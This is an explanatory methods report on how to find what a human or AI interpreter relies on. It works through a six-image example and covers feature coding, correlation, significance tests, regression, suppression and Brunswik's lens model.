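# Finding out what one interpreter relies on: correlation, pattern mining, surrogate models, heatmaps, prototypes, ablation and visualisation compared

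## Treating an interpreter as a function, and what "relies on" means

Interpretation analysis is the study of how a particular person or computer model turns inputs into judgements. The person might be an annotator who marks some social media posts as aggressive. The model might be an image classifier, or a large language model (LLM) that grades other models' answers. Anyone who uses or corrects such judgements will want to know what they are based on. They might ask whether the annotator responds to threats or only to swear words, whether the classifier relies on the dog or on the lawn behind it, and whether the LLM rewards correct answers or just long ones. Statistics, data mining, machine learning and psychology all have methods for finding out, mostly in separate literatures. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) brought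 them into one framework, which starts by treating the interpreter, whether person or model, as a mathematical function.

### The interpretation function

An interpreter is a human or machine that makes judgements. Its interpretation function f: I → M maps each input in a set I to a judgement in a set M. In Blandfort and colleagues' examples, an image classifier maps a set of images to a set of classes, and an annotator asked to spot sarcasm maps a set of tweets to the set {sarcastic, not sarcastic}. The function describes one interpreter in one set of circumstances, so the same annotator in a good mood and in a bad mood can count as two interpreters. A function always gives the same output for the same input, but people and LLMs often don't. The usual solution is to let f(x) stand for the probability of a judgement, or for its average over repeated trials.

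This definition leaves out what happens between input and judgement, so the same tools work on people and machines. Given a column of inputs and a column of judgements, a correlation coefficient is calculated the same way whether a brain or a neural network produced the judgements. Psychologists have long studied human judges this way. In Egon Brunswik's lens model, a judgement J is a weighted sum of observable cues, J = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + …, and the researcher estimates the weights from past judgements.

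Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied that model to the European Court of Human Rights and ten LLMs. They described 1,000 of the court's fair-trial cases with 45 yes/no cues, on matters such as delay and legal counsel, and fitted the same kind of regression to the court's and each LLM's decisions on those cases. This gave each decision-maker a list of weights, so they could compare the lists directly. The cosine similarity between an LLM's weights and the court's (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation) ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini.

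*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise applied the same measures to 21 LLM judges and, on a much smaller scale, to seven people. The people compared pairs of answers chosen because the LLMs disagreed about them. They agreed with each other on which answer was better 57.6% of the time, but on single attributes such as clarity 92.8% of the time. On a larger set of disputed pairs, the LLMs agreed with each other 49.8% and 84.3% of the time, respectively.

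### Six images and four possible rules

Blandfort and colleagues illustrate their framework with an invented user who likes or does not like each of six images. Three features describe each image: nudity, humour and explosions. We write them as three digits in that order, using 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, so 010 is an image with only humour. In the last column, 1 means that the user likes the image and 0 that the user does not.

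| Image | Digits | What it contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 | humour | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | nudity and explosions | 1 |
| 2 | 011 | humour and explosions | 1 |
| 3 | 110 | nudity and humour | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | nudity | 1 |
| 5 | 111 | all three | 0 |

Three yes/no features allow eight combinations, and the user never judged two of them: 000, which has none of the features, and 001, which has explosions only. The user might like or dislike each of these, so four different functions fit the six rows perfectly. In all four, the user likes an image with nudity exactly when it contains no humour. The functions differ only on the two unjudged combinations, both of which lack nudity.

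| 000 | 001 | What the user likes among images without nudity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | everything except humour without explosions |
| 0 | 1 | images with explosions |
| 1 | 0 | images with both humour and explosions, or with neither |
| 0 | 0 | only images with both humour and explosions |

We call the function in the top row the example rule. Across all eight combinations, it outputs "like" for every image without humour, and for an image with humour only if it has explosions and no nudity. The six judgements fit its three rivals equally well. But if we suppose that it is the user's true rule, we can check any method's output against a known answer.

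In real problems, far more functions fit the judgements than in this example. Each unjudged combination doubles the number that fit, and twenty yes/no features already allow 1,048,576 combinations. To conclude anything about the unjudged combinations, an analyst needs either more judgements or an assumption, for instance that the true rule is simple.

### Table, query and internal access

The analyst's access to the interpreter determines whether more judgements can be collected. With table access, the analyst has only a fixed list of inputs and judgements. Blandfort and colleagues assume this throughout and call it treating the interpreter as a black box. In work on AI audits, the phrase allows for more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the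 outputs. This is query access, which gives the analyst much more than table access does. In the running example, showing the user one image of type 000 and one of type 001 would leave only one possible function.

Table access is enough for questions about the list itself, such as which features tend to accompany a "like". It cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together, because no row shows one without the other. Query access lets us construct the missing cases. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did this for LLMs that assess freelancers. It generated every combination of a set of profile and project characteristics, so that each characteristic varied independently of the rest and its separate effect could be measured. As a result, the profiles do not resemble the real population of freelancers, a trade-off acknowledged in the paper.

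Machines are convenient subjects for this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) contrasts them with a firm's human hiring practices, which an auditor cannot easily rerun many times. A human annotator can also answer new questions, but costs money, gets tired, and may remember seeing the same picture without the explosion five minutes earlier. Even with a machine, an evaluator cannot test every possible input, and Casper and colleagues warn that the result then depends on which inputs the evaluator thought to try.

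Internal access means being able to read and change a model's weights and activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Casper and colleagues call the full version white-box access and lesser degrees grey-box access, such as seeing the probabilities from which a model samples its answer. Access depends partly on the investigator's role. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box investigators are typically the model's owners, grey-box investigators are companies that deploy someone else's model, and outside regulators get only inputs and outputs.

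Nothing comparable exists for human interpreters, and the evidence suggests that asking them what they rely on is a poor substitute. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a dataset in which 1,396 people first reported how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them, including factuality and fluency, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measures built to match it. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as those measures were. Concrete requests were more informative, in that participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. A self-report is therefore useful,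 but it is another output of the interpreter and needs to be checked against the interpreter's judgements like any other hypothesis.

### Three things "relies on" can mean

The claim that the user relies on nudity could mean association (nudity is statistically associated with the user's judgements), dependence (changing the nudity in an image changes the judgement) or computation (the user's thought process includes working out whether an image contains nudity and using the answer). Even in tiny examples, one of these can be true when another is false.

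Association is a property of the inputs and judgements together. A feature X and a judgement Y are associated if knowing X can change the probability of Y, meaning that P(Y | X) differs from P(Y) for some value of X. In the six rows, the user likes half the images with nudity (two of four) and half of those without (one of two), so the association is zero. Yet the user likes image 011 and not image 111, which differ only in nudity, so the judgement does depend on nudity if the three features capture everything the user responds to. (Two real photographs would differ in many other ways, which is a reason to prefer editing one photograph to comparing two.) The association is zero partly because of which images are in the list. If all eight combinations are counted once under the example rule, the user likes three of the four images without nudity and two of the four with it, so nudity and the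 judgement are associated.

A feature can also correlate with the output when the interpreter doesn't rely on it. If explosions mostly happen outdoors, outdoor scenes may correlate with likes even though the user is indifferent to scenery. Adjusting for the other features helps in such cases, but it can also hide a real dependence. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), which formally defines what makes a feature irrelevant, gives an example with two features that are always equal in the data and a function that averages them, f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Once x₂ is known, x₁ adds no information about the output, so it looks irrelevant after adjustment. But the function does depend on x₁, because changing x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

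Dependence is a property of f itself. The function depends on X if two inputs that differ only in X receive different judgements. In the running example, f depends on all three features, whichever of the four functions is true. Inputs 010 and 011 show this for explosions, and 101 and 111 show it for humour, as the earlier pair did for nudity. "Differ only in X" has two legitimate readings, because changing X can change other properties of the input. Adding an explosion to a picture, for example, also makes it brighter. If the user responds only to brightness, the explosion matters when brightness may change with it, but not when the analyst holds brightness fixed.

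An analyst can infer dependence from association by controlling the inputs. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which places intervening one rung above observing a correlation. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. But Raskutti and colleagues prove that if the analyst assigns a feature at random, it is associated with the outcome exactly when changing it has an effect.

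Behaviour alone cannot establish what an interpreter computes internally. Suppose two programs follow the example rule. One checks for humour and, if it finds any, checks for explosions without nudity. The other stores all eight answers and looks them up. They agree on every possible input, so no table or query can distinguish them, but only the first computes "explosions without nudity". For the same reason, Cao and colleagues say the weights they fitted to LLM judges describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation. A classifier that detects orange patches can also depend on explosions without computing whether there are any.

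Access to a model's internals helps, but a feature can be present inside a model without the model using it to produce its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, distinguished the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful probe shows that a feature can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

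The other complication is that several mechanisms may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and many different parts of it reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. Both of the candidate algorithms they tried also passed the standard causal test without error. This is the same problem as with the four functions, but at the level of mechanisms. Looking inside a network rules out some mechanisms but does not guarantee that only one is left.

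### One judgement or the whole function

Why the user liked a particular image and what the user likes in general are separate questions, and a feature can matter to one but not the other. Adding explosions to image 4 (100) gives 101, and both are "likes", so explosions are irrelevant to the judgement of image 4. Adding explosions to image 0 (010) turns a "dislike" into a "like", so they are decisive for that image, and any correct description of f must include them.

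A single judgement can also have more than one explanation. The user dislikes image 3 (110). Removing the humour would change that judgement. So would removing the nudity and adding explosions, which gives 011, though neither of those changes would be enough alone. Someone who tests one change at a time will find the first explanation but miss the second.

An explanation of one judgement doesn't automatically apply to the next. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) makes this point about counterfactual explanations, which name a change to an input that would alter its result. Such an explanation holds for that input but may not hold for others. One can collect these local results over many inputs to study the function as a whole, and *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) treats this as possible with attributions, the scores that divide one judgement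 among the parts of its input.

### What each method delivers

Bordt and colleagues describe an explanation method as something that takes a complicated function and returns a simpler object, often a short list of numbers. The methods differ first in the object they return. Blandfort and colleagues sort them into four families. Several of the model-based methods begin by training a stand-in for the interpreter, which may not always behave the same way. The table gives only the form of each method's result; the report discusses later which method suits which question.

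| Family | Method | What it delivers | For the six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | correlation | a coefficient | a number for how closely explosions and likes go together |
| Pattern mining | association rules | a rule | "if explosions, then like", true in two cases of three |
| Model-based | surrogate model | a stand-in model | a small decision tree that gives the same six answers |
| Model-based | heatmapping | a heatmap | a score for each part of image 3, for its share in the "dislike" |
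| Model-based | prototypes | a typical input | an image that stands for what the user likes |
| Model-based | ablation | a drop in performance | the accuracy a predictor loses without the humour feature |
| Visualisation | dimensionality reduction | a plot | six points, coloured by like and dislike |

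## Choosing the features and gathering the judgements

In the six-image table, the features were already chosen and the digits filled in. In a real study, somebody has to decide that nudity, humour and explosions are worth recording, check every image for them, and collect the user's judgements. Mistakes at this stage affect every later method, because correlation coefficients and decision trees are computed from the same columns.

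### Levels of description

A computer stores an image as pixels and a text as characters. Blandfort and colleagues advise against testing each pixel against the judgements. If the colour of one pixel correlates with a classifier's answer "dog", the correlation is hard to interpret and is probably an accident of the data.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained neural network computes from an input, usually predict judgements much better, since they capture content such as a dog wherever it appears in the picture. But a single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything we can name. Blandfort and colleagues suspect that if one neuron in VGG, an image-recognition network, correlated with a different classifier's "dog" answers, we would learn more about VGG than about that classifier.

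Named features such as "contains humour" are easy to understand and often come from the research question. To find out whether a classifier prefers cats to dogs, for example, we need to record which images contain cats and which contain dogs. But we can leave out a feature that matters. If nobody had recorded humour, images 3 and 4 would have the same description (nudity, no explosions) but opposite judgements, and the user would look erratic.

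The usual protection is to study the task before writing the list. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Dhami and Ayton did this for British bail decisions. They read the research literature, legal guidelines and training material, interviewed judges and watched hearings, and ended up with nine features, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's community ties. Embeddings can then serve as a check. If a model trained on them predicts the judgements far better than one trained on the named features, the list is probably missing something. (Algorithms can also propose features, as the section on pattern mining explains.)

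### Coding by hand, by codebook and by language model

Coding means recording the value of each feature for each input. One careful person may be enough to code explosions, but people coding humour need a codebook, which is a written set of definitions, rules and examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives a codebook for how specific a student's goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the Friday tutorial and the five articles to read for it scores 2. Four expert annotators reached an agreement above 0.85 on this task.

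Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement among coders. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*). Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Trained coders can agree closely even when the written rules are insufficient. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for classifying politicians' statements about European Council summits, such as whether a politician is claiming credit or shifting blame. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Apparently, some of the rules came up in the team's discussions but were never written down, so a language model could not use them.

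Tai and Li therefore propose an audit for anyone who uses an LLM as the coder. The researcher compares the LLM's codes with human reference codes, finds the categories it confuses, and reads five to ten of the affected documents for each pattern of error. The LLM may have misapplied a clear rule, the human code may be wrong, the rule may be unclear, or the concept itself may need a new decision. The researcher rewrites only the unclear rules, then tests the new versions on fresh documents. In both codebooks Tai and Li audited, the rewrites reduced the errors they targeted. Tai and Li also replaced the category names with meaningless labels, to see whether the LLM's performance depended on the name of a category as well as its definition.

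An LLM coder is also an interpreter with its own dependencies. Letting the model under study code its own inputs is risky, because whatever influences its judgements may also influence its coding. For the same reason, coders should not see the judgements.

### What coding errors do to an effect

Random errors in coding a feature make it look less important than it is. Suppose that half of a set of images contain humour, and that the user likes 80% of the images without it and 40% of those with it, a gap of 40 points. If the coder gets humour wrong in a random 10% of images, a tenth of each labelled group belongs in the other. The user then appears to like 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76% of the "humourless" images and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44% of the "humorous" ones, so the gap shrinks to 32 points. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, random error in a predictor reduced a regression slope from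 0.49 to 0.29.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create an effect where none exists. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even an LLM with 95% accuracy can bias the results by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, humour and explosions might each occur in half of 100 images, independently of each other, and the user might like exactly the images with explosions. The coder mistakes five of the 25 humourless explosions for slapstick but labels everything else correctly, so its accuracy on humour is 95%. The user then likes 30 of the 55 images coded as humorous (55%) and 20 of the other 45 (44%), so humour seems to attract likes.

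The judgements need the same care if an LLM codes them, for example by reducing written verdicts to yes or no. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated this with a true effect of 1.0. A coder with random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62, and two coders with higher accuracy but systematic errors gave more misleading results. The risk also depends on the feature. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared 18 LLMs on 37 coding tasks and estimated how often their codes would lead a researcher to a wrong statistical conclusion. For some model configurations, the rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing.

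Analysts can correct for some of this by coding a random subset by hand, measuring how the LLM's codes differ from the human ones, and adjusting the estimates. Where no trustworthy human codes exist, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect codings of the same feature. Neither approach helps if the feature's definition is wrong. In simulations for *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete codebook left a bias that correction could not remove, even as the LLM's error approached zero.

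### Checking that the features vary

No method can show that a feature matters if the feature never varies in the sample. If every image contained humour, for example, we could not find out what the user does without it. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, made the same point about variables that an experimenter holds constant.

Each feature should also vary in combination with the others. The six images lack at least one combination of humour and nudity, even though humour alone seems to vary enough, being present in four images and absent in two.

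| Combination | Six images | All eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| nudity and humour | 2 | 2 |
| nudity without humour | 2 | 2 |
| humour without nudity | 2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 2 |

Both images without nudity contain humour, so the six rows cannot show whether humour matters when nudity is absent. Under the example rule, humour does matter there, because the user likes 000 and dislikes 010. An analyst who does this count before collecting judgements can still look for the missing images. An analyst with only table access can at best limit the conclusion to images that contain nudity or humour.

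### Natural samples and factorial designs

Features are often correlated in cases found in the wild. Let X be 1 for images with nudity and Y be 1 for images with humour, and let each be 0 otherwise. Their covariance is the average of XY minus the average of X times the average of Y. For the six images this is 2/6 − (4/6 × 4/6) = −1/9. Dividing by the variance, which is 2/9 for both features, gives a correlation of −0.5. Such correlations make it hard to attribute an effect to one feature, a problem discussed in the next section.

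A factorial design removes them by including every combination equally often. With all eight images, the covariance is 2/8 − (4/8 × 4/8) = 0. The same holds for any pair of yes/no features in a full factorial design, since half of the cases with one feature also have the other. The LLM hiring study described earlier used this approach. Nine yes/no features would need 512 cases, so researchers often use a selected fraction of the combinations. This can keep the individual features uncorrelated but makes some of their joint effects impossible to tell apart.

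Separating clues that normally occur together makes the cases less realistic. Brunswik called this "artificial untying", because it destroys relationships that exist outside the laboratory. He saw two problems with it. People learn to judge in surroundings where one clue can stand in for another, and may judge differently once the experimenter has separated the clues. Results from odd cases also may not apply to ordinary ones. The Brunswik Society (2022) quotes his alternative, which was to sample situations from an environment as researchers sample people from a population. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his own attempt. For four weeks an experimenter periodically stopped a student during her daily routine, 180 times in all, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik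 proposed to leave the natural correlations alone and separate the variables afterwards, in the analysis. This works only if the variables sometimes occur apart.

Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared the two designs for human judges. Six reported differences and three did not. In the most striking study, seven livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 features when rating 64 constructed descriptions of pigs, but fewer than three when rating photographs of real pigs. However, there were only eight photographs, and a regression on so few cases can hardly detect more than a few features, however many the experts used. In a study of car buyers, the designs gave different weights to two features, but the resulting models predicted new judgements equally well. This evidence is thin and comes from people, and an LLM may react differently from them to unrealistic cases, such as a job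 applicant with an impossible combination of features.

Even in Brunswik's tradition, 33 of the 42 studies that used constructed cases chose the convenient factorial design, and Dhami and colleagues found that none of those 33 had filtered out unrealistic cases. Filtering is an easy compromise, but it brings back some correlation between features. Removing 000 and 001 from the eight combinations, for example, leaves the six images, in which the first two features correlate at −0.5. When the interpreter can be queried, it makes sense to use a factorial set to find out which features the judgements depend on, and a natural sample to test how well those findings predict judgements of ordinary cases.

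### Measuring the interpreter's consistency

Some of the cases should appear twice. The bail study gave each of 81 judges 41 invented cases, seven of which were duplicates. According to Dhami and Mumpower, most people's judgements on the first and second showing generally correlate only moderately in studies of this kind. In research cited by He and colleagues, people became less consistent as the number of features grew, while LLMs were often more consistent than people.

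An interpreter's consistency limits how well any explanation can predict their judgements. Suppose an interpreter follows a fixed yes/no rule but reverses 10% of judgements at random each time the cases are shown. Two judgements of the same case agree if neither is reversed (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both are (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the interpreter agrees with itself 82% of the time. An analyst who discovered the exact rule would predict 90% of single judgements, the highest accuracy possible. An explanation that reaches 88% has therefore captured nearly all of what can be predicted.

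In practice the analyst sees only the 82%, and has to assume how the reversals are spread across cases to estimate the ceiling, the best possible prediction rate. If reversals are equally likely for every case, the ceiling is 90%. If the interpreter is perfectly steady on 64% of cases and tosses a coin on the other 36%, self-agreement is still 82% (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5), but the ceiling is also 82%. Showing some cases many times would reveal which description is closer.

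Seven duplicates give only a rough estimate of self-agreement. An interpreter with a true self-agreement of 82% would match on all seven about a quarter of the time (0.82⁷ ≈ 0.25) and look perfectly consistent. A hundred duplicates reduce the standard error to about four percentage points. People may remember their first answer, so the two showings should be well separated. An LLM set to always select the most probable output may repeat itself almost exactly and still change its answer when someone rewords the prompt. Fang and colleagues warn that small changes in prompts, settings and even computing environments can alter an LLM's output, so some of an LLM's repeats should vary details that ought not to matter.

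Repeats also help to tell a missing feature from an inconsistent user. With humour left out of the table, showing images 3 and 4 again would reveal which problem it is. If the user gives each image the same answer as before, the descriptions are too coarse, but if the answer to either image changes, the user is inconsistent.

### Setting cases aside for confirmation

Before anyone looks for patterns, some of the cases should go into a separate file that stays closed until the analysis is finished. With enough candidate features, some will fit by luck. A feature assigned by coin toss has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six of the user's judgements and the same chance of being their exact opposite. Among 100 such features, about three will therefore appear to explain the user perfectly, but they would do no better than chance on fresh cases.

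Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, used this kind of test in 1955. Ten clinicians had estimated 78 patients' intelligence from their responses to inkblots. Hammond fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. Dhami and colleagues report that such tests have remained rare in research on human judges, although methodologists often recommend them.

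Fang and colleagues suggest a three-way data split for choosing an LLM coder's prompt, which suits the search for explanations equally well. The analyst explores freely in the first part and uses the second to choose among a fixed list of candidates. The third part, about 20–30% of the cases, is used only once, to measure how well the chosen candidate does. Duplicates and edited versions of an image should all go into the same part, because otherwise the final test includes cases the analyst has effectively already seen.

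## Correlation, significance tests and regression on the judgements

The simplest way to analyse a table of judgements is to measure how strongly each feature, taken separately, correlates with the judgements. The arithmetic is easy, but the results are often misread because a strong correlation can arise by chance and a feature that matters can have a correlation of zero.

### Measures of correlation

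Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. It lies between −1 and 1 and equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The user likes three of the six images. Four of the six contain humour, and the user likes only one of those. The covariance of humour and "like" is therefore 1/6 − (4/6 × 3/6) = −1/6. The standard deviations are about 0.47 and 0.5, so the correlation is about −0.71.

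| Feature | Likes with the feature | Likes without it | Correlation with "like" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nudity | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| humour | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | −0.71 |
| explosions | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of values. It reaches 1 whenever one column always rises with the other, even if the relationship is curved. Suppose an LLM gives longer essays higher grades, but each extra page adds less than the one before. Spearman's coefficient for length and grade is then 1, while Pearson's is lower. For columns with only two values, like those in the table, the two coefficients are identical.

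Both coefficients can miss relationships that change direction. Blandfort and colleagues give the example of a variable X spread evenly between −3 and 3. Its correlation with X² is zero on both measures, although X determines X² completely. A grader who prefers essays of medium length could likewise produce a zero correlation between length and grade. Distance correlation can detect such relationships. It measures whether inputs that lie far apart on one variable also tend to lie far apart on the other, and it is zero only if the variables are independent. But it has no sign, so it does not show whether a feature attracts likes or puts the user off.

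Distance correlation also gives nudity a score of zero, because for two yes/no columns it equals Pearson's coefficient without the sign. The user does respond to nudity, as images 011 and 111 show, but no measure calculated from nudity and likes alone can detect this.

### Significance

Six images are too few to rely on a correlation, even one as strong as −0.71. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this extreme. There are 20 ways to distribute three likes over six images. In four of them, the user likes both images without humour, as happened here. In another four, the user dislikes both, which is equally extreme in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 8/20 = 0.4, which is too high to conclude anything about humour from these six cases.

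Six judgements are too few to establish anything about any feature. Even a feature that matched the three likes perfectly would get a p-value of 2/20 = 0.1, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the proportions for humour were the same in 18 images, with the user liking all six without humour and three of the twelve with it, the p-value would be 0.009.

Tiny correlations become significant in large samples, so a small p-value does not mean a feature matters much. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. To compare two groups of images, the analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, as Blandfort and colleagues warn.

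### Testing many features at once

Suppose we test 20 features that the user ignores, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analysts therefore use a stricter threshold when they run more tests.

The Holm procedure limits the risk of even one false alarm. With four features, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 of 0.05, finds the largest one that passes, and accepts it along with all smaller ones. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, Holm accepts two features and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits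 listing candidates to test on fresh cases, while Holm suits a final claim.

Laubrock used both in a study of whether language models can tell human texts from AI texts. The study compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In 14 of 18 comparisons, the answers separated the two kinds of text less well after post-training, and six of these decreases remained significant after the Holm correction. Laubrock decided which 18 comparisons to count as one set only after inspecting the results. With a stricter correction across every contrast tested, five of the six remained significant. The 18 comparisons came from only six model families, so they were not independent, and Laubrock based the main conclusion on the six family averages.

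### Regression and suppression

Multiple regression estimates a weight for every feature at once. For the six images, the equation with the smallest squared errors is

like = 1.33 − 0.5 × nudity − 1.0 × humour + 0.33 × explosions

Its R² is 0.78, so its predictions account for 78% of the variance in the judgements. If we count predictions above 0.5 as "like", it gets all six images right.

Nudity now has a weight of −0.5 despite its zero correlation. Among the humorous images, the user likes one of the two without nudity and neither of the two with it, a difference of −0.5. But both images without humour contain nudity, and the user likes them both. Overall, the user therefore likes half the images with nudity, the same share as without it. The link between nudity and humour hides this effect until the regression holds humour fixed, which statisticians call suppression.

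However, such a weight does not prove that the interpreter uses the feature. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) discusses a case where a judgement correlates 0.40 with one feature and zero with another, and the two features correlate 0.71. With all variables on the same scale, the regression weights are 0.80 and −0.57. This could happen if the first feature were a humour score that counts jokes and slapstick equally, the second counted slapstick alone, and the user cared only about jokes. The regression subtracts the slapstick from the humour score to recover the jokes, so slapstick gets a negative weight even though the user is indifferent to it. As Hoffman points out, the second feature's weight would be the same if the judge had never seen that feature.

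Hoffman's remedy was the relative weight, which multiplies a feature's standardised weight by its correlation with the judgement and divides by R². The relative weights add up to 1, and a feature with no correlation gets zero. This is right for slapstick but wrong for the six images, where humour gets 0.86, explosions 0.14 and nudity zero. The analyst cannot tell the two cases apart from the correlations and weights alone, and has to change the feature itself and see whether the judgement changes, as in the ablation experiments discussed later.

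Canonical correlation analysis extends regression to several outputs, such as whether the user likes an image and how long they look at it. It finds the weighted sum of features and the weighted sum of outputs that correlate most strongly with each other. With only one output, it amounts to ordinary regression. Blandfort and colleagues report weights of 0.43 for nudity, 0.85 for humour and −0.30 for explosions for the weighted sum that correlates most negatively with "like". Apart from rounding, these are the regression weights above, rescaled and with their signs reversed.

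### Confounding

A confounder is a third factor that creates or distorts an association between a feature and the judgement. Usually it is something in the input that nobody recorded. For example, if we leave humour out of the regression, the weight of nudity changes from −0.5 to 0. Every weight therefore depends on which features are included. Adding a column for the confounder helps, but only if the analyst has thought of it.

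Hoffman showed the judges only a profile of scores and used the same scores in the regression, so no unrecorded feature of the patient could influence the judgements. This made the task artificial, since a clinician would normally meet the patient. Even with this control, the scores can correlate with one another. If two scores nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to determine from the regression which one the judge uses, and changing a few cases may move most of the weight from one to the other.

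### Models of human judges

Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct for both but doesn't specify the structure. Similarly, an equation can predict a person's judgements without describing how the person reached them. The two programs for the example rule also gave the same answers in different ways.

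Two of Hoffman's judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores each, and did so again several days later. Weighted sums of the scores correlated 0.95 with one judge's estimates and 0.83 with the other's. Hoffman used the repeats to correct for inconsistency, dividing each correlation by the square root of the judge's agreement with himself. The first correlation rose to 1, so a weighted sum accounted for everything predictable in that judge's estimates. The second rose only to 0.91, which left about 18% of the variance unexplained. The judges also divided 100 points among the nine scores to show how important they thought each one was. The first judge, whose estimates the weighted sum fitted perfectly after correction, described his own weights less accurately than the second did.

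An equation that reproduces a judge's habits without the lapses might be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic, using only the 11 scale scores of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and then compared the model's predictions and the psychologist's ratings with those diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. Models fitted to only a tenth of the patients were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons on the rest.

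The gain is small and disappears when we average the psychologists' ratings. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, while a regression model of that mean correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the regression had little left to remove, and it lost some valid information that a weighted sum could not express.

### The lens model equation

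Goldberg's analysis used an equation from Brunswik's lens model that splits a judge's accuracy into parts. It requires two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the judgements and one predicting the truth:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these values from 78 papers covering five decades, 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements.

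| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a, achievement | correlation between the judgements and the truth | 0.55 |
| R_e, predictability | how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.79 |
| R_s, consistency | how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | 0.80 |
| G, matching | correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.81 |
| C, the unmodelled part | correlation between the errors of the two regressions | 0.05 |

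For Goldberg's psychologists, the averages were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first part of the equation is then 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 ≈ 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, and their sum is close to the psychologists' actual accuracy of 0.28. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no unmodelled part, so its accuracy is G × R_e, or 0.31.

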